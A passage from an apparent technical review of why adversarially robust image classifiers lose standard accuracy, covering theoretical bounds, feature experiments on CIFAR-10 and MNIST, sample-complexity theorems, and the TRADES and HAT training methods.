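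Bhagoji and colleagues applied this method to 2,000 training images from each of two classes in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. With a limit on the change to each pixel, the classes were so well separated that the bound was of little use. With a limit on Euclidean distance, adversarially trained networks had a higher robust error than the bound requires, and on CIFAR-10 training stopped converging beyond a distance of 1.5. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to more than two classes. These bounds show that trained networks fall short of what is possible on a particular sample, but a classifier that memorised the sample could reach them, which is also a limitation of the distances.

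Zhang and Sun (2024) argue the opposite, that the classes do overlap, in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*. Their example is a picture that looks like a cat but could be the back of a dog. If a picture could have either label, no classifier can be right every time, and requiring robustness extends the problem to all pictures within ε of it. They estimate that certified robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a classifier is proven to label correctly under any attack within ε, cannot exceed 67.49% on CIFAR-10. The best method they cite had reached 62.84% by 2023.

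This estimate depends on a model of how CIFAR-10 images are distributed, which Zhang and Sun build by spreading probability around each known image. How much the classes overlap depends partly on how widely they spread it. They also define robustness strictly and note that robust accuracy as researchers normally measure it can exceed their bounds. Even a correct limit on robust accuracy would not establish a trade-off, because the most robust classifier might also be the most accurate, as in the earlier example of wide stripes.

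### Training results and dropout

Yang and colleagues also trained networks on the four datasets. The loss of accuracy did not follow the separation between classes. TRADES, a method that balances natural and boundary error, lowered standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 8.3 points compared with normal training. On MNIST, where the smallest distance between classes is also about seven times ε, the larger of two networks lost no accuracy. Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet fell 2.7 points, although its classes are 36 times ε apart.

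The robust CIFAR-10 networks did much better on training images than on test images, so Yang and colleagues tried dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, which makes it harder for the network to rely on any particular combination of them. With TRADES at a middle setting, and with robust accuracy measured under a ten-step PGD attack, the results were:

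| | SVHN, no dropout | SVHN, dropout | CIFAR-10, no dropout | CIFAR-10, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy, training images | 99.3% | 94.6% | 99.8% | 99.0% |
| Standard accuracy, test images | 91.9% | 94.1% | 85.6% | 86.4% |
| Robust accuracy, training images | 87.7% | 70.3% | 94.3% | 84.0% |
| Robust accuracy, test images | 54.4% | 62.4% | 46.6% | 49.0% |

On SVHN, dropout improved both standard and robust test accuracy, so part of the original loss was avoidable. The gap in standard accuracy between training and test images almost disappeared, but about two thirds of that change came from lower accuracy on the training images. The network was still 2.6 points less accurate on test images than a normally trained network with dropout.

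The gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller. Standard accuracy rose by 0.9 points but stayed 7.4 points below the level reached with normal training. When Yang and colleagues added dropout to ordinary adversarial training, standard accuracy rose from 83.5% to 85.2%, but robust accuracy fell slightly, from 43.5% to 43.1%.

They also trained networks with access to the test images. On CIFAR-10, the network had 100.00% standard accuracy and 99.99% robust accuracy. They take this as evidence that networks can represent a classifier that is both accurate and robust, but memorisation could explain these scores, as it could the perfect training scores of Mądry's network.

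### Learning from features that people cannot see

A normally trained network may be accurate partly because it uses patterns that an attacker can reverse. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether such patterns really predict the labels of new images. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst change in the allowed set S:

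$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in S} y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition, but an attacker can make it point to the wrong class on average.

To isolate these features, Ilyas and colleagues first trained an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. For each training image, they chose a new class and used PGD to make a small change, with a Euclidean length of at most 0.5, that led the classifier to predict that class. They saved the altered image with the new class as its label. The resulting dataset looks mislabelled to a person, since a picture that clearly shows a cat may be labelled "deer". They then trained a new network on this dataset in the normal way and tested it on unmodified images with their correct labels.

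In one version, they chose the new class at random, so the visible content of an image said almost nothing about its label. In another, they always moved to the next class on the list, so every cat became a "deer". The accuracy of the new networks on ordinary test images was:

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
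| Altered images, next class on the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The version with the next class is the stronger test. A network that had learned from the visible content would call a cat a "deer" and get almost every test picture wrong. The CIFAR-10 network gave the correct label 43.7% of the time and the next label on the list only 16.2%. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues made the small changes by attacking an adversarially trained classifier, which depends much less on non-robust features. A network trained on those images gave the correct label 5.8% of the time and the next label 65.5%. The relabelling procedure alone therefore does not explain the result.

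In a second experiment, they tried to remove the non-robust features. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same activity as the training image in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. Normal training on these adjusted images gave 85.4% standard accuracy and 48.2% robust accuracy against changes of length 0.25, compared with 95.3% and 4.5% for normal training on the original images. The training method was the same, so the difference in robustness came from the data.

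*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) repeats this second experiment, making one set of images with an adversarially trained network and another with a normally trained one. Networks trained on either set did well on ordinary test images, but only those trained on the first set were noticeably robust. The paper also describes "adversarial bugs", attacks that exploit a flaw in one network's weights without using any predictive feature. Ilyas and colleagues also allow for other causes of adversarial examples, so their account explains some attacks but perhaps not all.

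### How both findings can be true

Ilyas and colleagues show that non-robust features help to predict the label, while Yang and colleagues argue that an accurate classifier doesn't need them. Both can be true, as in the task of Tsipras and colleagues when its strong feature is always right (p = 1). Averaging the weak features gives the right answer 99.9% of the time, but an attacker can reverse them all. Suppose someone reversed them on a random half of the inputs and swapped those inputs' labels. A classifier trained on the result would learn to average the weak features and would still be 99.9% accurate on ordinary inputs. But the sign of the strong feature gives perfect standard and robust accuracy on the original task.

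Ilyas and colleagues give a similar example with two features. Normal training uses both and finds a classifier that is accurate but fragile, while adversarial training ignores the fragile feature and finds one that is perfectly accurate and robust. If photographs are like this, adversarial training loses accuracy only because networks have not learned the robust features well enough. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that one reason is that a network that discards the fragile features gets less information from each image, so it should need more images.

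Neither the relabelling experiment nor the distances between images can show whether the robust features alone are enough to classify every image correctly, so neither can establish whether the trade-off is inherent.

### The argument from human vision

Researchers often cite human vision as evidence that robust features are enough for accurate classification. People can name the animal in a photograph, and they usually give the same answer after a small adversarial change. That would make human vision an accurate and robust classifier, so the trade-off could not be inherent to the task.

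The claim about accuracy is strong if the correct label is the one people agree on, but weaker for pictures that people find ambiguous and on benchmarks where networks outscore people. The claim about robustness is harder to check. Attackers design their changes by following a network's gradients, and nobody can compute the gradients of a person's visual system. People's resistance to attacks designed for networks therefore gives only an upper bound on their robustness, just as a network's accuracy under a weak attack gives only an upper bound on its own.

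Even if the argument succeeds, it reveals little about what a network can learn from 50,000 tiny pictures, since people learn to see from much richer experience. It also assumes that the allowed changes never alter what a picture shows.

### Changes that alter what a picture shows

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested that assumption on MNIST. They studied small changes that turn one digit into another while the network keeps its old answer, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. A network that makes this mistake is excessively invariant, meaning it ignores differences that matter. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, had already changed the class-specific content of almost any MNIST or ImageNet image without changing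 a network's hidden activity.

Tramèr and colleagues made these examples automatically by finding a similar image of a different digit, shifting or rotating it slightly to match the original, and moving the original towards it as far as ε allowed. One of them also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. At ε = 0.3, the automatic method succeeded on 21% of images and hand editing on 26%. At ε = 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%.

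Networks trained to resist small changes did worse on these images. On the successful examples at ε = 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, while Mądry's adversarially trained network never agreed with them. Another network was proven to keep the correct original label on at least 87% of test images under any change up to 0.4. On the hand-edited images at that limit, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is valid, but it assumes the original label is still correct even when people see a different digit.

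These results also show that r-separation doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier agrees with people. Yang and colleagues found that MNIST digits from different classes are at least 0.737 apart, so a classifier can label all those images correctly and keep its labels under any change up to about 0.37. But people see a different digit in some images only 0.3 from the original, and such a classifier would mislabel them. MNIST doesn't contain these images because its creators centred and cleaned the digits. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that even an infinitely large dataset of this kind might not contain them, so ordinary test accuracy wouldn't reveal the errors.

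If ε is large enough for an allowed change to alter what a picture shows, the usual measure of robust accuracy counts a classifier as wrong when it labels the altered picture correctly. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (2023) compares several definitions of robustness. Some require the original label after every allowed change, while others require the true label of the altered input or consider only changes that preserve the true label. The definitions agree when no allowed change alters the true label. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) proposes adapting the required robustness to the distance between classes in the data instead of using one ε everywhere.

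Using a different ε for each image would not fully solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues show two changes of equal Euclidean length to an ImageNet photograph. One replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, and the other adds noise that people can't see. A classifier that ignores every change of that length misses the pineapple, and one that resists only shorter changes may be fooled by the noise. Tramèr and colleagues also prove that finding a distance that always matches human judgement is as hard as solving the classification task.

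For colour photographs, the cited examples use larger changes than the standard tests. A change of 16/255 can make a cat look like a shower curtain, but the usual limit on ImageNet is 4/255. On CIFAR-10, where the usual limit is 8/255, changes of 25/255 can reliably fool people and changes of 32/255 can blend one class into another. The objection is therefore weaker at the usual limits, though a much smaller change might still alter a picture that was already ambiguous. On MNIST, even networks trained with ε below 0.1 were more prone to excessive invariance than an undefended network.

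## Theorems in which limited data or model size causes the loss

Adversarial training can lower standard accuracy even when a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, because a learner with limited data and a limited range of classifiers may not find it. Theorists have built tasks in which these limits cause the loss of accuracy. The tasks differ greatly in how much extra data, or how much larger a model, would remove that loss.

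### A correct label that makes predictions worse

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, give an example in linear regression. The labels contain no noise, so the true weights θ* predict every label exactly. But the model has more weights than training examples, and many sets of weights fit the examples perfectly. The learner picks the set with the smallest Euclidean length, as gradient descent does when it starts from zero.

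Suppose there are three features and the true weights are (1, 0, 1). The only training example is e₃ = (0, 0, 1), with label 1. It fixes the third weight at 1 but doesn't constrain the other two, so the learner sets those to 0. Now add the example e₁ + e₂ = (1, 1, 0). Its correct label is also 1, so it can stand for a perturbed version of e₃ with the same label. The first two weights must now add up to 1, and the shortest solution is (½, ½).

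If the features vary independently around zero, with variance 1 on the first axis and 10 on the second, the average squared error on new inputs is

$$L(\theta) = 1\cdot(\theta_1 - 1)^2 + 10\cdot(\theta_2 - 0)^2$$

The third weight doesn't appear because both fits get it right. The standard fit (0, 0) has an error of 1, and the augmented fit (½, ½) has an error of 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75. The added example halved the mistake in the first weight but moved the second weight away from its correct value of 0, where mistakes count ten times as much. With these true weights, the added example increases the error whenever the second variance is more than three times the first.

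### The role of inductive bias

Raghunathan and colleagues prove a formula for any training set and any correctly labelled additions. Take the part of θ* that the original examples leave undetermined. Let v be the component of it that the added examples pin down, and w the component that stays undetermined. If Σ is again the covariance matrix of the features, then

$$L(\hat\theta_{\text{std}}) - L(\hat\theta_{\text{aug}}) = v^\top \Sigma v + 2\,w^\top \Sigma v$$

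The first term is the benefit of knowing more about the true weights, and it is never negative. The other term can be negative, and the additions raise the error when the two terms sum to less than zero. In the example, v is (½, ½) and w is (½, −½), so the benefit is 2.75, the other term is −4.5, and the error rises by 1.75.

Such a rise cannot occur if Σ is the identity matrix (so every direction has the same variance), if the examples together determine all the weights, or if only one example is added and it lies along an eigenvector of Σ, such as e₁ or e₂.

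The condition on Σ shows that the loss comes from the learner's inductive bias, which is its rule for choosing among the solutions that fit the data. Here the rule favors short weight vectors and treats all directions alike, but the error depends on how much the inputs vary in each direction. If both variances were 1, the same added example would have cut the error from 1 to 0.5. The label is correct and the model can represent the true weights, so the loss comes from neither a labeling error nor a limited model. More data would remove the loss, because with enough examples only one weight vector fits.

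Raghunathan and colleagues gave an earlier example in 2019 that uses curves instead of weights. Most inputs are whole numbers, a few lie slightly to one side of one, and the correct output is the nearest whole number. The true function is a staircase, but a straight line fits almost all the inputs, and standard training finds this line from a few examples. Adversarial training also requires the prediction to stay flat around each training input. With 40 examples, it produced a staircase with large errors where examples were missing, but with 25,000 it beat standard training. When the true function was flat, adversarial training helped at every sample size. The 2020 paper proves a related result for linear regression: adversarial examples can raise the standard error a lot only if the true weights are much larger than those of the standard fit, meaning that the true function is more complex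 than the fitted one.

### Robust self-training

The analysis suggests a remedy, which is to keep the robust model close to the standard one in the directions that matter for accuracy. Robust self-training does this with unlabelled inputs, which are usually much cheaper than labelled ones:

1. Train a model normally on the labelled examples.
2. Use this model to label a large collection of unlabelled inputs.
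3. Train a new model on both collections, penalising its errors on the unmodified inputs and on their worst permitted perturbations.

Several groups, one of them including Raghunathan, had proposed the procedure in 2019 to raise robust accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in noiseless linear regression it also protects standard accuracy. They assume unlimited unlabelled inputs and perturbations that never change the true value. The new model must fit the labelled examples exactly and give the same answer to every input and its perturbations. Among the weights that meet these demands, the procedure picks those that disagree least with the first model on the unlabelled inputs. The average squared disagreement is

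$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x^\top\theta - x^\top\hat\theta_{\text{std}})^2\big] = (\theta-\hat\theta_{\text{std}})^\top \Sigma\, (\theta-\hat\theta_{\text{std}})$$

This is a squared distance between two sets of weights, and it weights each direction exactly as the standard error does. Write it as ‖θ − θ̂_std‖²_Σ. The weights that meet the demands form a flat set, such as a line or a plane, and θ* belongs to it. The new model, θ̂_rst, is the point of this set nearest to the first model, so Pythagoras's theorem gives

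$$\|\hat\theta_{\text{std}}-\theta^*\|_\Sigma^2 = \|\hat\theta_{\text{std}}-\hat\theta_{\text{rst}}\|_\Sigma^2 + \|\hat\theta_{\text{rst}}-\theta^*\|_\Sigma^2$$

The left side is the first model's standard error, and the last term is the new model's, so the new model's standard error is no larger than the first model's. The new model's robust error equals its standard error, because a perturbation changes neither its prediction nor the true value.

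In the three-feature example, the procedure minimises θ₁² + 10θ₂² while keeping θ₁ + θ₂ = 1. The solution is (10/11, 1/11). Its error is about 0.09, compared with 1 for the standard fit and 2.75 for the augmented one. The first model labelled the inputs poorly because it ignored the first feature. The unlabelled inputs still helped, since they showed how much each feature varies.

The assumption that perturbations leave the true value unchanged is strong in a linear model, because it holds only for perturbations perpendicular to θ*. Javanmard and colleagues studied an attacker who can move the features in any direction and so can change the true value. In their regression task, the trade-off remains even with unlimited data. Self-training recovered part of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10, but Raghunathan and colleagues leave open whether enough unlabelled data could recover all of it for neural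 networks.

### How many more examples robustness needs

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, compared how many examples are needed for standard and robust accuracy. Their main task has two equally common Gaussian classes centred on θ* and −θ*, with d features and noise of standard deviation σ in each feature.

Suppose d is 10,000, every entry of θ* is 1 and σ is 6. A learner sees one example, multiplies it by its label and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. Each weight is 1 plus large noise, but the noise mostly cancels over 10,000 features, and the classifier gets 99.7% of new inputs right. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.25 does damage proportional to the absolute size of the weights, which averages 4.9. This damage does not cancel, so robust accuracy is about 28%. Averaging four examples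 halves the noise in the weights and raises robust accuracy to about 97%.

Schmidt and colleagues let σ grow with the fourth root of d, so that one example always suffices for a standard error of 1%. For ε up to ¼, an average of about ε²√d examples, times a constant, then gives a robust error of at most 1%. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better. If the number of examples satisfies

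$$n \le c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}$$

for a certain constant c, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error close to ½, no better than always giving the same answer. A hundredfold increase in features thus requires roughly ten times as many examples.

The proof depends on how much a learner can know about θ* after n examples. If the learner starts with no knowledge of θ*, its best guess is a vector z, and new inputs from the two classes look to it like noise around z and −z. With few examples, every entry of z is smaller than ε in absolute value. The attacker can then subtract z from inputs of one class and add it to inputs of the other, which makes the two classes look the same to any learner with those examples. A learner with more examples would know θ* better, and the same attack would fail.

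Tsipras and colleagues used a similar attack to prove that the trade-off in their task is inherent, but in this task the conflict disappears with more data. A classifier that used θ* itself would have almost perfect standard and robust accuracy in the numerical example. The theorem concerns only robust accuracy, so it explains why robust accuracy is low on new inputs but not, by itself, why standard accuracy falls. Raghunathan and colleagues' example explains that fall.

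How many extra examples robustness requires also depends on the type of data. In another task, Schmidt and colleagues made every feature +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each feature to +1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1 and needs only one example. On MNIST, where images are nearly black and white, adding a similar thresholding layer greatly reduced how many images networks needed to become robust. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

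### Simple classifiers and complex ones

Rounding adds little complexity to a linear classifier, but robustness can require much more. In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) set aside the difficulty of learning and asked how complex a robust classifier has to be.

One of the tasks again has features of +1 or −1, each of which matches the label with probability 0.51. With 40,000 features, the sum of the features averages 800 in the direction of the correct label, with a standard deviation of 200, so its sign is almost always right. An attacker who can change each feature by ½ can shift the sum by 20,000. Every linear classifier is vulnerable to this attack, while rounding defeats it completely. Nakkiran also proves a trade-off for linear classifiers that either count a feature or ignore it. For some constant γ that doesn't depend on the number of features,

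$$\text{robust error} + (\text{standard error})^{\gamma} \ge 1$$

A classifier that uses more features is more accurate but gives the attacker more features to change. This trade-off holds for these classifiers no matter how much data they are trained on, although the task has a solution that is both accurate and robust.

In the other task, the input contains a string of bits z and a number, ε·g(z), where g is a function that outputs 0 or 1 and is extremely hard to compute. The label is g(z). A standard classifier reads the label from that number and is always right. An attacker can erase the number, so a robust classifier must compute g from the bits. A perfect robust classifier exists, but any classifier that runs in less than exponential time is barely better than guessing under attack. Nakkiran admits that such a function is unlikely to occur in nature and suggests a milder version, in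 which g is too hard only for networks up to a certain size. A larger network would remove the trade-off in that version.

### Parameters for a smooth fit

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, estimate the necessary size without choosing a particular function g. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in a model's output and the change in the input that causes it. A model with a small Lipschitz constant responds only slightly to small changes. Suppose a model with p parameters fits n noisy labels of d-dimensional inputs more closely than the true function would. Apart from logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the noise and the closeness of the fit, its Lipschitz constant must satisfy

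$$\operatorname{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

About n parameters are enough to fit n labels, but a smooth fit in d dimensions takes about nd. The argument relies on isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions that makes a smooth function nearly constant on almost all inputs. A function with Lipschitz constant L, chosen before seeing the data, therefore rarely takes two clearly different values, and the chance that it fits n random labels of +1 and −1 is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L². Equivalently, L must be at least about √(nd/p), which is the law.

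Roughly nd parameters are also enough for a smooth fit, because a model can store every training input with its label and place a smooth bump around each one. Such a model may be useless on new inputs, so the law sets a minimum size for a smooth fit but doesn't guarantee accuracy at that size. If training forces a smaller model to be smooth, the model must fit the training labels less closely, which may lower its standard accuracy.

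Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with real datasets, though they call the comparison highly speculative. They replace the number of pixels with a guess at the much smaller number of dimensions along which images vary. For MNIST, this gives a minimum of one to ten million parameters, whereas robust accuracy in experiments by Mądry and colleagues rose sharply at about 200,000. For ImageNet, the estimate is 10 to 100 billion parameters, about a hundred times the size of the robustly trained networks of the time.

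The law also assumes that the labels are noisy and that the model fits the noise, so it would not apply if training stopped before that point. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the law's requirement on the inputs, and *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) obtains the same bound for a wider family of distributions under an extra condition on the model. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) extends the law to classifiers and shows that one that is too small but fits its training data must have either a large Lipschitz constant or low confidence in its answers. Bubeck and Sellke left open how the law relates to robust accuracy on new data, and *Does Order Matter* (2026) takes up that problem.

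### When more data widens the gap

Extra examples may at first increase the accuracy loss, even if unlimited data would remove it. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, studied two Gaussian classes with a loss function equal to minus the score of the correct label. A larger score always lowers this function, so they limited the size of each weight. For each feature, the learner multiplies each example's value by its label and averages the results. Standard training gives the feature the largest weight allowed, with the same sign as this average. Adversarial training does the same if the absolute value of the average exceeds ε, and otherwise gives the feature no weight.

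Take a single feature with a class mean of 1, a standard deviation of 2 and weights between −1 and 1. The best possible average loss is then −1. The expected loss after adversarial training exceeds the expected loss after standard training by the following amounts:

| Training examples | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.9 | ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
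| 100 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 1.00 |

With one example, both kinds of training often get the sign wrong, so the gap between them is small. With 16 examples, standard training nearly always gets it right, while adversarial training still often discards the feature. If ε is less than the class mean, the average eventually stays above ε as examples are added, and the gap closes. Chen and colleagues prove that the gap grows and then shrinks in this way, and that it grows for longer as ε approaches the mean. Someone who doesn't know the distribution cannot predict when more data will start to help.

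If ε is larger than the mean, the gap grows with every training example. Discarding the feature is then the right defence, as in Tsipras and colleagues' task, so this trade-off is inherent.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is provably unavoidable for existing adversarial training. This claim is too strong for weak attacks, where their own theorem shows that the gap shrinks to zero. Their loss also differs from accuracy, since halving every weight of a linear classifier makes the loss worse without changing any predicted labels.

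### No free robustness

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, prove a more discouraging result, in which the attack is weak and a perfect robust classifier exists, but no realistic amount of data is enough to find it. They call it "No Free Robustness". For any number n of training examples, they construct a family of tasks with these properties:

- Every task has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy.
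- One simple learning algorithm finds a linear classifier with 100% standard accuracy on every task.
- Every learning algorithm has an average robust accuracy below 51%.

The construction needs only 23 features for 50,000 examples, the number of training images in CIFAR-10. The first 22 are each +1 or −1, chosen at random, and an arbitrary rule φ assigns a label to each of their 2²² (about 4.2 million) combinations. The last feature is the label multiplied by a tiny number δ, so its sign alone is enough for perfect standard accuracy. A classifier that ignores the last feature, rounds the others to +1 or −1 and applies φ is also always correct, and no small change to the input will alter its answer.

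An attacker who can change the input by δ sets the last feature to zero. The learner must then rely on φ, but 50,000 examples cover at most 1.2% of the combinations. Because φ is arbitrary, a learner cannot infer the labels of unseen combinations from these examples, and on average it gets half of them right. Its average robust accuracy is therefore at most 50.6%. If adversarial training makes the learner ignore the last feature, its standard accuracy has the same limit, a loss of almost 50 points.

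Prach and Lampert fix the number of examples before they choose the tasks, so a learner with enough data could solve any one of them. For example, a learner that had seen all 4.2 million combinations could look up the answer. But each additional feature doubles the number of combinations, and the amount of data required grows exponentially.

They also prove that exponentially many examples are always enough when the inputs lie between 0 and 1 and some classifier is robust to changes of δ in every feature. With at least

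$$n \ge 37\left\lceil \frac{1}{\delta} \right\rceil^{d}$$

examples, copying the label of the nearest training example gives an average robust accuracy of at least 99% against changes of δ/2. This is a guarantee in principle only. For the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image and a δ of 8/255, the required number has more than 4,600 digits.

### What separates the hopeful theorems from the others

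Whether more data can remove the loss depends partly on the strength of the attack. Raghunathan and colleagues consider only perturbations that do not change the true value, and in Schmidt and colleagues' task ε is well below the typical distance from a class centre to the midpoint. The attack is similarly limited in Chen and colleagues' weak-attack case. In all three settings, the accurate solution is also robust, and enough data leads to it. More data cannot help once the attacker can erase the difference between the classes, as in Chen and colleagues' strong-attack case.

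The other is the complexity of the robust rule. Linear regression has one unknown weight per feature, so each example also helps predict the answers for new inputs. In Prach and Lampert's task, the rule consists of millions of unrelated answers, and each example reveals only one of them. Nakkiran's hard function creates a similar computational obstacle, because even a learner with unlimited data would need an impractically large or slow classifier.

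Robust self-training removes the need for further human labels but not the need to see enough inputs. In Prach and Lampert's task, a normally trained classifier labels every unlabelled input correctly by reading the last feature. The learner would still have to collect millions of unlabelled inputs, and that number doubles with each additional feature.

Two recent theorems are compatible with the claim that robustness needs more data on particular tasks, because their guarantees cover the worst possible distribution for a given class of classifiers. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) shows that the number of examples needed for robust learning grows only in proportion to the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The best previous bound was exponential. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with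 Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. The class of all rules on 22 binary features has a VC dimension of about 4.2 million, so the general guarantee for ordinary learning also requires millions of examples. Ordinary learning is easy in Prach and Lampert's task only because of the last feature, and a worst-case guarantee does not depend on that feature. Similarly, in Schmidt and colleagues' task, linear classifiers on d features have a VC dimension of about d, which already exceeds the √d examples that robustness needs.

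The guarantees also depend on the learning method. There are some classes that no method can learn robustly if it must pick a single classifier from the class. Bagging trains many classifiers on different samples of the data and lets them vote, so its final answer can lie outside the class. Ordinary adversarial training picks one set of weights for one network, and the theorems don't guarantee that it will do equally well.

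Prach and Lampert tested whether CIFAR-10 resembles the artificial task in their theorem, where large features are hard to learn from and tiny features predict the label. They split the images into principal components, directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. The components after the first 512 together contain about 2% of the variance, yet a standard network trained on them alone had about 85% standard accuracy. Features this small are of little use to a robust classifier. The first 16 components contain about 72% of the variance, but a standard network trained on them alone had about 43% accuracy on test images, despite labelling at least 99% of the training images correctly.

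When Prach and Lampert kept only the first 16 components and those after 512, accuracy was 86% with standard training and 35% with robust training. With complete images, one of their networks reached a certified robust accuracy of 61.7% against changes of Euclidean length 36/255. The middle components therefore seem to contain robust patterns that can be learned from 50,000 images. CIFAR-10 has tiny predictive features like those in the pessimistic theorem, but its robust rule is not an arbitrary list of answers.

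## Experiments that change how robust classifiers are trained

If the training method causes part of the drop in accuracy, a better method should recover that part with the same images and a network of the same size. Most experiments that test this use CIFAR-10 with ε at or near 8/255, and many use ResNet-18, a fairly small network.

### The TRADES loss

Mądry and colleagues' objective compares the network's prediction for an attacked image with the correct label. TRADES, the method that Zhang and colleagues designed, splits this comparison in two. If f_θ(x) stands for the probabilities that the network gives to the labels, and ℓ measures how far a prediction is from its target, TRADES minimises

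$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big) \;+\; \beta\,\max_{\delta\in S}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x),\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unmodified image. The second is the most that a permitted change to the image can alter the network's prediction. This second term doesn't involve the label, so it is small whenever the network gives the same answer everywhere within ε of the image, even if that answer is wrong.

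The weight β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, sets the balance. With β = 0, the method is standard training. In their example of alternating stripes, a very large β leads to the classifier that always gives the same answer.

Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten values of β and attacked each network with 20-step PGD. Some of the results were:

| Weight β | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
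|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 4 | 82.9% | 50.3% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Each additional point of robust accuracy requires giving up much more standard accuracy as β increases. Robust accuracy rises by more than six points for each point of standard accuracy lost between β = 0.1 and β = 0.2, but by only a third of a point between β = 4 and β = 5. A single figure for the loss in standard accuracy therefore depends heavily on which β the developer chose. On MNIST with ε = 0.1, increasing β from 0.1 to 5 in the same method raised robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowered standard accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

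The curve describes one method on one network, so another method may do better at every point. TRADES itself improved on the earlier method of Mądry and colleagues. On the larger architecture they used, TRADES with β = 1 had 88.6% standard and 49.1% robust accuracy, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for their network under the same kind of attack. The earlier training objective therefore caused some of the original loss in standard accuracy. But most of that loss remained, since a normally trained network of this architecture reached 95.3%.

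The sweep also helps in judging later methods. A network that is more accurate but less robust than another may lie elsewhere on the same curve. A method has reduced the trade-off only if it raises one kind of accuracy without the usual loss of the other.

### Margins wider than necessary

An image's margin is its distance from the decision boundary. Robustness to changes of size ε requires a margin of at least ε, but a wider margin brings no further benefit in the standard test. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, argue that adversarial training widens the margin more than necessary in some directions. The boundary then moves into regions that contain ordinary images of other classes, which the network mislabels.

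Helper-based adversarial training (HAT) adds a term to the TRADES loss and trains on extra, deliberately mislabeled examples. If an altered cat picture is labeled "dog", the network has to place a boundary between that picture and the original, which limits how far the "cat" region can spread in that direction.

The *Helper-based Adversarial Training* (HAT) code repository lists a ResNet-18 with 84.9% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 49.1% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, without extra data. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (Pang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports 81.5% and 49.1% for TRADES on the same architecture, using a separate implementation. If the two set-ups are comparable, HAT recovered about three points of standard accuracy without losing robustness. This is one of the larger gains from a change of method alone, and it suggests that TRADES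 lost accuracy that robustness at this ε did not require.

### A different target for nearby inputs

Pang and colleagues blame the trade-off on the way adversarial training defines robustness. Suppose that 90% of pictures that look exactly like x are cats, but only 60% of those that look exactly like x′, a slightly different picture within ε of x. A model that gives a 90% probability of "cat" for x and 60% for x′ is as accurate as possible. Adversarial training still penalises it, because when x′ is made by altering x, the target for x′ stays at 90%. Giving both pictures similar probabilities can reduce the penalty, but it makes the model's predictions too smooth.

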